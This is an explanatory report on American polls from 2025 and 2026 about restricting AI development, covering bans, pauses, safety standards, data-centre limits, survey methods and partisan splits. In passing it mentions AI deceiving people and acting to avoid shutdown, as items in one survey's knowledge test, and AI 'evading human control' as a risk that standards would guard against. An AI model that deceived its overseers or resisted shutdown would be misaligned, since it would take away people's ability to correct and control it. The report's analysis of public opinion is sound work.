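# Public Support for Restricting AI Development, and What Voters Take It to Mean

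## What restricting AI can mean, and how polls measure opinion on it

Restricting AI means placing a binding limit on building, releasing or using artificial intelligence. The limit can be as light as a duty to publish test results or as heavy as a permanent prohibition, and since 2025 pollsters, most of them American, have asked about nearly everything in between. Majorities usually say yes, but it is harder to tell what they are agreeing to. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, respondents preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%.

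Figures like these can be read in three ways. The public may have called for a halt to AI development. It may want safety rules rather than a ban. Or most people may never have thought about the matter until a pollster asked, and the majority opinions are too weakly held to count as a mandate for anything. Choosing between these readings depends partly on what the terms mean and partly on how the polls were conducted.

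### The range of restrictions

The proposals run, roughly, from mild to severe:

1. Rules on particular uses leave the technology alone and forbid certain things people do with it. One example is a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which a bipartisan majority favoured in a 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation.
2. Disclosure rules make developers publish information, such as the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems.
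3. Mandatory safety standards set duties that developers must meet while they carry on building, such as guardrails that stop a model from helping to make bioweapons.
4. Approval before release gives a public body the power to keep a finished system off the market, as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do.
5. Limits on data centres restrict the buildings full of specialised computers on which companies train and run AI. In November 2026 voters passed more than 30 ballot measures of this kind, according to Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*.
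6. A pause halts development of some class of AI until a date or a condition. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.
7. A ban prohibits a class of AI, permanently unless the text says otherwise. The same bill would ban superintelligence.

Small differences in wording change a proposal's place on this list. Requiring developers to submit a model for review is weaker than requiring them to get approval, because a reviewer may have no power to refuse. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight found that 89% of US adults backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% backed federal authority to block a risky one.

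The severity of a restriction also depends on how much it covers. A permanent ban on a kind of AI that nobody has built yet may cost a company less this year than a six-month pause on every advanced model. Limits on data centres are even harder to rank by severity, because they restrict hardware rather than software. A town that refuses a data centre may be concerned about its electricity supply rather than AI.

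Pollsters do not use these words consistently. The "ban" in the AI Policy Institute's survey would be a pause under the definitions above, because the full question wording in *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a law making more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until further research proves them safe. "Slowing down" is even vaguer, because almost anything on the list from standards upwards would slow development somewhat. A September 2026 poll, which CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

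### Frontier AI, superintelligence and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and journalists call the companies that build them frontier labs. A law about "the most advanced models" would cover different models each year as new ones are released. The AI Policy Institute's ban question used a fixed threshold instead: the AI systems that existed in June 2026.

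Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places it one step beyond "artificial general intelligence", which would equal human reasoning, and describes both as theoretical. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which might not require outperforming people at every task. Speaking at the United Nations in September 2026, President Donald Trump proposed calling AI in general "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Someone who learned the term from Trump and someone who learned it from Sanders could therefore give opposite answers to the same poll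 question even if they held the same views on AI.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model and nudges the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. For common designs, engineers estimate about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about

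6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers find training compute a convenient measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But compute is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, the same amount of compute yields a stronger model, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

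### How a poll works

A pollster questions a sample of people and infers from their answers what everyone thinks. The inference is safest when the sample is selected at random, as it is for a probability panel. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at the Pew Research Center, explains in the center's *Q&A* on the future of polling that Pew draws addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post. Nobody can volunteer. NORC at the University of Chicago runs the same type of panel, which the Associated Press and NORC used to interview 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these adults, 64% said AI is developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

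Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, usually for small rewards. This is quicker and cheaper, and the AI Policy Institute ran its June survey this way in two days. Kennedy worries most about people who rush through surveys for the money. They tend to answer "yes" or "approve", which inflates support for whatever the question proposes. AI also makes fraud easier. In Kennedy's example, someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could earn $30,000 a month, while the same person cheating in Pew's panel would earn about $22.

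Pew runs only probability surveys and has an interest in defending them, but Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in polls often match probability polls on what all adults think about a topic, and that a few probability polls in recent elections were badly wrong because of poor weighting. Kennedy finds opt-in results least reliable for young adults and for rare behaviours.

The warning about young adults matters for AI because two polls found opposite age patterns in concern about it. In the AI Policy Institute's opt-in survey, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. In the Associated Press's probability poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60, according to the AP report in Fortune, *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026). The polls also differed in their questions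 and populations, so panel type may not explain the conflicting results.

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting those from under-represented groups more heavily. The AI Policy Institute weighted on gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Suppose only 40% of its respondents had been men, against a target of 48%. Each man would then count as 48/40 = 1.2 people, and each woman as 52/60 = 0.87. In that survey, 47% of men and 65% of women were more concerned than excited, so weighting would lower the overall figure from 58% to 56%, the number the institute published. Weighting cannot fix differences within a group. If the men who join survey panels think differently about technology from the men who don't, counting each of them as 1.2 people makes the error bigger.

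The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth through the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, it is 1.96 × 0.0158, or 3.1 percentage points, which is the margin Napolitan News Service (2026) gave for a March survey of exactly 1,000 registered voters. In that survey, 43% said that lightly regulated AI companies were a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China take the lead, and 33% said the reverse. The 43% therefore represents a share between about 40% and 46%. The gap between two answers in one poll has a wider margin, here about 5.4 points, and the ten-point lead is larger than that.

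A smaller reported margin of error does not always mean a better poll. Weighting makes estimates more variable, and some pollsters include this in the margin while others use only the basic formula. The formula gives 3.1 points for the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 voters, but the institute reports 4.2, about the margin for a purely random sample of 540 people. The AP-NORC poll reports 2.9 points where the formula gives 2.1. The formula also assumes random selection. For an opt-in panel, the margin is valid only if weighting has removed every relevant difference between people who sign up and people who don't, which no calculation can confirm. No margin of error covers the effect of a badly worded question.

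Polls also differ in the population they are meant to represent. AP-NORC and Verasight interviewed adults, including people who never vote. Napolitan News Service interviewed registered voters. The AI Policy Institute interviewed likely voters, whom pollsters expect to vote based on past voting or stated intention; 95% of its sample said they had voted in 2024. Researchers need a sample of adults to make claims about "the public", though a sample of likely voters is more useful to a candidate concerned about the next election.

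### Three ways of asking

Some questions ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. The AI Policy Institute used this form for the sentence "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 86% agreed. Such questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. A statement can also include a premise. Another item in the survey combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the proposal that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Respondents could not accept one part and reject the other, and 84% agreed with the whole statement.

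Other questions ask whether people support or oppose a proposal. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar plan in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Such a question presents one proposal by itself, so each respondent has to assume the alternative, which might be doing nothing, a milder law, or whatever they think Congress would otherwise pass. Some pollsters include arguments from both sides. When the AI Policy Institute did so, support ranged from 55% for shared international standards to 71% for mandatory safety tests before release, well below the 82% to 86% who agreed with statements it presented without arguments. The proposals differed from those statements, so the form of the question cannot explain the whole gap.

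A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, though usually with a "not sure" option. Given a choice between required and voluntary government review of advanced models, 65% of the institute's sample chose required review and 22% chose voluntary. This format guards better against acquiescence because respondents have no single statement to agree with. However, it only ranks the options offered, so someone who picks a ban over no regulation prefers the ban but may dislike both.

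### The political setting in autumn 2026

Most of the relevant polls come from a few unusual months. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, publicly warning that the race to build superhuman systems could kill everyone. On 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered the most detailed plan. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee and listed possible international agreements from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a "speed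 limit" on AI that builds improved versions of itself would be the hardest.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for a slowdown. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some executives resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Trump resisted slowing down, arguing that it would hand the advantage to China, and told the United Nations on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He later softened his tone, saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

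Congress has passed no statute restricting the development of frontier AI, though many have been drafted. One bipartisan House draft would stop states from making their own rules for three years, an arrangement known as pre-emption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). States have acted on their own. California already has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September its governor signed an order to bring it into effect sooner.

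Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House, as Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. Hashim judges that AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, and Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the main campaign issue, so the result was not a referendum on AI. The new Congress sits from January 2027, and Trump can still veto any federal AI law, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 35 Republicans in the House and up to 13 in the Senate.

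## The view that the public has already asked for restrictions

Some campaigners for limits on AI think polls have already settled that the public wants them. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) makes the boldest version of this claim. The consumer-advocacy group's list of 24 American polls, published in April, concludes that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment" and that any lawmaker who sides with the industry is defying them. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) makes a milder claim. The institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults and saw in the results "a clear mandate" for policymakers and companies to "advance cautiously and responsibly". Senator Sanders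 and Representative Casar, the sponsors of the pause-and-ban bill, can cite the Data for Progress survey reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

The case rests on agreement between polls. Any one poll can mislead because of who answered it or how the pollster phrased the questions, but a fault in one method would not show up in every poll. News organisations, universities and advocacy groups have polled people by telephone, text message and web panel, and most have found majorities of around two-thirds in favour of restrictions.

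This argument would be good if the pollsters had all asked the same question, but they didn't. Some asked whether AI is moving too fast, some whether the government should regulate it more, and a few whether development of some kind of AI should stop. They also surveyed only Americans, so the agreement is limited to one country's public.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults surveyed on 17–23 February said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said "at about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. Seven months later, in the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slow.

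Other polls found different shares of people who think AI is moving too fast. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-leaning firm, surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March, and 57% said "It's moving too fast". An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The lowest figure, half of voters, is from a September poll reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026).

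Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as 57% to 71%. Even the match between Pew and AP-NORC is partly a coincidence. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one, while 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, about 75% in Pew's poll said "too fast", compared with 65% in AP-NORC's. Still, nearly every pollster finds that a majority say "too fast", and "too slow" always stays below 10%.

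But people who say AI is moving "too fast" haven't said what should be done about it, and they aren't necessarily pessimistic about the technology. In the Blue Rose survey, 44% of people called themselves optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic. Since 57% said it was moving too fast, at least 16% of the sample said so without calling themselves pessimistic.

People can also have different kinds of AI in mind. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worried mainly about losing his job and could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A limit on driverless freight might satisfy someone with that worry, while a pause on frontier models might not help them. In the poll the article reports, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or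 very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

The polls on the speed of AI development support the claim that unease is widespread, but the people who are uneasy may want a halt, retraining schemes, or simply more care from companies.

### Whether the government should regulate more

Wanting regulation is closer to asking for restrictions, and the majorities here are also large. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, but pollsters with less of a stake have found similar results.

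The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania twice asked a probability panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults said "too little" between 17 February and 20 March, and 68% of 1,320 said so between 16 June and 19 July. In both surveys, 8% said "too much".

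Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that a still larger share, 74%, said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. Another 13% said it was doing enough. The poll had no separate category for people who thought the government was doing too much.

Large majorities still support AI rules when pollsters mention that development might slow. This is a mild test of an objection that opponents of regulation could raise, that people like rules only until they hear the drawbacks. In a September 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, included in Public Citizen's list, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% in favour of making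 AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% against. In December 2025, Fox News interviewed about 1,000 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, and roughly eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advance.

But slower progress is a small sacrifice for anyone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Losing to China is a more serious one. In the Napolitan News Service survey, which named China as the possible winner, more voters still worried about light regulation than about strict rules, but they were not a majority, and nearly a quarter of voters were not sure.

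More importantly for the size of any mandate, support for "more regulation" doesn't show how much more people want. A parent who wants chatbots to carry warnings for children and an activist who wants to shut down the frontier labs would both tell Annenberg that the government has done too little. Because no federal statute restricts frontier AI, almost any new rule would count as more regulation.

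Many people who use AI often also want more regulation. In the Navigator poll, 62% of frequent AI users wanted more, close to the figure for everyone. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said "too little", against 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Answers varied more with people's attitude to AI than with how much they used it. In its separate report on the spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped the answers by the effect people expected AI to have on the country over the next ten years. Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% thought the government had done too little. Among those who expected a very positive one, 43% thought so, while 53% thought the amount of regulation was about right.

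That appears to conflict with Navigator's finding that 57% of people who love AI want more regulation. Annenberg had only 84 people in its most positive group, so its 43% could easily be ten points off. People can also love using a chatbot without expecting AI to do the country much good.

### Agreement between the parties

American majorities on AI regulation come from both parties, unlike those on most regulatory questions, which come mainly from one. This is probably the best argument for the mandate view.

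| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | AI is developing too fast | 76% | not reported | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Wants more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Gallup, September 2025 (Public Citizen) | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 79% |

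Republican majorities are smaller, though, and a few may only reflect sampling error. In Annenberg's spring survey, 53% of the 510 Republicans said "too little". The margin of error on that figure, allowing for weighting, is between five and six points, so the true share could have been under half. By the summer the figure was 58%, which is above half by more than the margin of error.

Some of the gap may reflect opinions of President Trump more than opinions of AI. In 2026, a question about whether "the government" has done too little is partly a question about his administration, and a Republican who likes him may be reluctant to say yes. The Napolitan survey asked about companies and China without naming an administration, and Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call light regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%.

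Both parties also want some of the same things from AI policy. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed on the environment and competition with other countries. So a Republican and a Democrat who agree that AI is moving too fast may disagree about whether to slow it down if China doesn't.

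### The trend since 2023

Public Citizen says public opinion has been consistent over the past decade and has turned "even more sharply" against AI in the last few years. The oldest poll on its list dates from December 2021, so the claim about a decade is exaggerated. Whether opinion has turned sharply depends on which poll question one follows.

The longest series of comparable answers comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

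| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change in public concern came in the first eight months, just after the public release of ChatGPT, and concern has been flat since. This is evidence against the claim that the public is turning steadily against AI, but it supports the mandate view, because an opinion that has lasted three years is not a passing scare. The early polls on policy fit this pattern. In August 2023, 72% of voters already preferred slowing AI down, according to an AI Policy Institute poll.

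Other repeated polls do show attitudes toward AI worsening recently. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% that September. Gallup (2026), in its yearly survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, most of all among young adults.

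Demand for regulation has probably grown, though by less than some headlines suggest. YouGov recorded the steepest rise, of 15 points to 72% in the year to September 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Navigator found 66% in October 2026, six points more than in December 2025 and a somewhat larger change than chance would usually produce between two polls of 1,000 people. Annenberg found a rise of 2.5 points between spring and summer, which chance could easily explain. Even among the 1,241 people it interviewed both times, whose answers allow a more sensitive test, the change was not statistically significant.

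None of these series can isolate the effect of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the heads of the big labs endorsed a slowdown. The question on speed comes closest. Pew's 63% dates from well before those events and AP-NORC's 64% from just after them. The two organisations offered different answer options, so the comparison could miss a small shift. But the majority existed before the warnings that might seem to explain it.

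### Whether development should stop

Public Citizen says that voters oppose AI's development and support prohibition, which is a stronger claim than that AI is moving "too fast" or needs "more regulation". Only one of the 24 polls it lists, by the Future of Life Institute, reports majority support for halting development. The others mostly concern topics such as deepfakes in political adverts, chatbots for children, federal pre-emption of state laws, or regulation in general.

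This view therefore relies heavily on the institute's survey. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the public-affairs firm questioned 2,000 adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. They also read that some companies intend to build it, and that supporters promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

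About 34% said that such AI should not be developed until people can show it is safe and controllable, and another 30% said it should never be developed, for a total of 64%. For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals across many fields, 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety and 17% said never. Most respondents therefore supported at least a pause on advanced AI, but less than a third supported a permanent ban.

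In a separate set of questions, the firm listed several approaches to AI development and asked whether people supported each one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% of adults must have supported both. Those answers can be consistent, since someone might want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But because the questions didn't ask people to choose between the two, the 64% doesn't show how many prefer a pause to regulation.

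The institute's most quoted figure, that only 5% of adults support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, is weaker. It counts only respondents who want advanced AI "as quickly as possible". Respondents could also say that companies should develop it through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. Including them raises the total to 16% for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI, which is still a small minority but about three times as large.

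A Bryson Gillette survey suggests that people who know more about AI want tighter limits. It scored respondents on how well they recognised what current systems can do. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never built or held back until proven safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the test included whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who have followed the news about AI's dangers would score well on it, so the result may partly reflect that high scorers were already worried about AI. By contrast, 46% of those who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development.

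Two later surveys asked about superintelligence more directly. On 19–20 February, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) presented a series of statements to 1,004 likely voters from online panels. One called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Sixty-nine per cent agreed and 9% disagreed.

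This response was lukewarm by the standards of that survey. Respondents had just read six pairs of opposing statements about AI, mostly concerning control, monopoly and harm, and were rating principles under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". Between 62% and 69% strongly agreed with each of the other four principles in that group, which included an off switch. For the prohibition, 45% strongly agreed and 24% were not sure, a larger unsure share than for the others.

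Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters on the subject again in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm defined superintelligent AI as a system that outsmarts people in almost every field, such as research, strategy and persuasion. The poll found that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. This is real opposition to companies building the technology, but it isn't quite support for a law. A voter could dislike what a company is doing without wanting to make it a crime, or might object less if a public laboratory were doing the work.

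The majorities for stopping thus come mainly from a group that campaigns on the issue, a progressive polling firm and a public-affairs firm that has worked with the campaigners. That alone is not a reason to dismiss the results. When the Future of Life Institute asked about regulation, its 73% nearly matched Quinnipiac's 74%, so its sample was not obviously skewed. The independent polls described here included no question about superintelligence by itself, so they cannot confirm or refute the 58%.

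In September 2026, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven per cent said the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. So 77% wanted a slower pace than the present one, but fewer than a third wanted even a temporary halt. Lack of concern does not explain the low support for a halt, since 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

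The contrast with the institute's 64% for an immediate pause is probably due in large part to the question format. Many people supported a pause when they didn't have to choose between it and other options, but most of them seem to have preferred slowing down when that was on the same list. In September, CBS News reported the same preference for slowing over stopping.

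## The view that voters want safety rules and not a ban

When Quinnipiac listed both options, its respondents preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. The AI Policy Institute had similarly concluded in June 2026 that voters reject an AI industry without rules but choose a ban only when a pollster offers them nothing milder.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, takes a similar position on policy. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, and called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Three weeks earlier, he had also urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal that would end "the reckless competition". His remarks were about what Congress should do, so the polling evidence for this view comes mainly from the institute.

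The AI Policy Institute is not neutral. Its *New Polling* (2026), an announcement of two earlier surveys, describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI". A sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for legislation. The institute also wrote the survey questions, so its description of the option closest to its own position matters.

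### Three contests and one ranking

The June survey set out three approaches to regulating AI and had respondents choose between two at a time. In the toplines, the AI Policy Institute's published list of questions and results, the options are roughly these:

- No regulation: AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements". Users alone would answer for illegal activity, and the companies producing the models would face no additional rules.
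- Regulatory guardrails, which the institute's report calls mandatory standards: companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. The models would need guardrails against extreme risks, including the use of AI to create bioweapons and AI "evading human control".
- Ban: building AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal for the time being. Companies could build them only after more research had proved them safe.

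Respondents also answered a parallel set of questions about data centres in their own communities. The table gives the results of all six contests, with the winner's share first. The remaining respondents were not sure.

| Contest | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards over no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards over a ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
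| A ban over no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Data centres with AI guardrails over data centres without AI rules | 73–6 | 72–8 | 76–6 | 71–5 |
| Data centres with AI guardrails over no new data centres | 47–38 | 44–44 | 54–29 | 42–41 |
| No new data centres over data centres without AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |

The majority preferences in the first three rows put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The order is the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Majority preferences don't always produce a ranking, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A.

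The same people appear to have answered all three questions, because the toplines flag questions that went to only part of the sample and these carry no flag. Since 63% picked the ban over no regulation and only 21% picked it over standards, at least 42% of the sample, or two-thirds of those who picked the ban over no regulation, must not have picked it over standards. By similar arithmetic, at least 44% picked standards both times it was offered (78 + 66 − 100).

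These limits give a rough forecast of how people would answer if offered all three options together, which the institute didn't do. If people kept to the preferences they had given, standards would get between 44% and 66%, the ban at most 21%, and no regulation at most 8%. Quinnipiac asked a somewhat similar question in September, and 30% chose to stop development until safety can be evaluated. The two polls differ in their options and samples, and the public warnings of September came between them. Together they suggest that a halt is the first choice of between a fifth and a third of Americans.

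Support for a ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative the institute offered. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by almost four to one, but they preferred standards to the ban by three to one. Had the institute asked only one of its three questions, it could have accurately reported either that voters want a ban or that they reject one, based on the same 1,007 people surveyed over the same two days.

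Many polls offer voters only two options. In the institute's surveys of January and February 2026, which covered ten competitive House districts and eight states, 81% of voters preferred guardrails to no regulation. The announcement gave no result for a ban. The Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) offered a choice between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who wanted AI stopped would have had to choose "guardrails" in one survey and "careful" in the other. The large majorities for moderate-sounding options include an unknown number of people who want something stricter, so they don't show that voters oppose a ban.

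### Whether the wording favoured standards

The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and runaway AI. A ban on more powerful systems would presumably be meant to prevent them too, but the ban option did not mention any such danger. A respondent reading quickly could conclude that standards deal with the danger while a ban merely stops progress.

The three contests above also leave out the drawbacks of each option. Respondents did not read that standards might slow American companies, that a company might pass the required tests and still release something dangerous, or that China might continue without a ban of its own. The AI Policy Institute says its forced choices mostly paired each option with its strongest objection, which fairly describes some other questions in the survey, whose introductions warn about red tape and slower innovation.

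The rest of the survey provides a partial test of whether naming the dangers affected people's answers. The institute treats eight questions as different ways of asking about support for federal oversight, and only some mention bioweapons.

| Question | Mentions bioweapons | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | yes | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | no, but mentions weaponisation | 71% | 13% |
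| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | yes | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | no | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | no | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | no | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | no | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | yes | 59% | 23% |

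Mentioning bioweapons made no obvious difference to support. The third and fourth rows are the closest comparison, since both questions offered a choice between government review and a lighter approach. Review got 69% in the third row, where the option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, and 68% in the fourth, where it listed no dangers. Among the questions about a single proposal, the one with the most alarming list had the least support.

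This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. If the survey followed the order of the toplines, respondents read about bioweapons immediately before the question about drug-style review, so the danger may still have been on their minds. Only one of the eight questions mentions AI evading human control. The proposal in that question has the highest support, but it is also set against the weakest alternative, because "no regulation" is a more extreme position than voluntary review or company-led standards. The toplines include no test that separates these explanations. Such a test would ask random halves of the sample to choose between standards and a ban, with the dangers left out of the standards option for one half.

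The institute attributes the range in support, from 59% to 78%, to framing. Framing surely explains some of it, but the questions also propose different policies. A voter could want mandatory standards and still doubt that government testers should have early access to private companies' models. The eight results establish that support for oversight doesn't depend on one particular wording, since even the lowest level of support is more than twice the opposition.

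None of the eight includes a ban, though, so they support only the claim that voters reject an unregulated industry. The only evidence in this survey that voters also prefer rules to a ban is the 66% to 21% result.

The sample is less of a concern than the wording. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in panels through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey participants, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. In 2023 it paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the answers closely matched. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check could not detect a fault common to such panels. But careless respondents who click at random would pull a two-way result towards a tie, so random clicking is unlikely to explain a lead of 66% to 21%.

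An outside poll from August 2026, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), found that 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. That 34-point lead is large, but smaller than the leads in the institute's similar questions.

### The same pattern with data centres

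The data-centre questions repeat the experiment with a restriction that voters can picture more easily. Both offered the option of barring companies from building new data centres "in your community". When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose to bar them. This fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on the AI systems, such as rules on safety, security and transparency, safeguards against extreme dangers, and retraining for workers.

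The AI Policy Institute concludes that "What voters oppose is data centers without rules." That must be true of many voters, because at least 19% of the sample changed their answer when the survey introduced the rules. But two-thirds of the local ban's supporters still backed it, compared with one-third for the ban on more powerful AI. Nearly two in five voters rejected a data centre even with AI guardrails.

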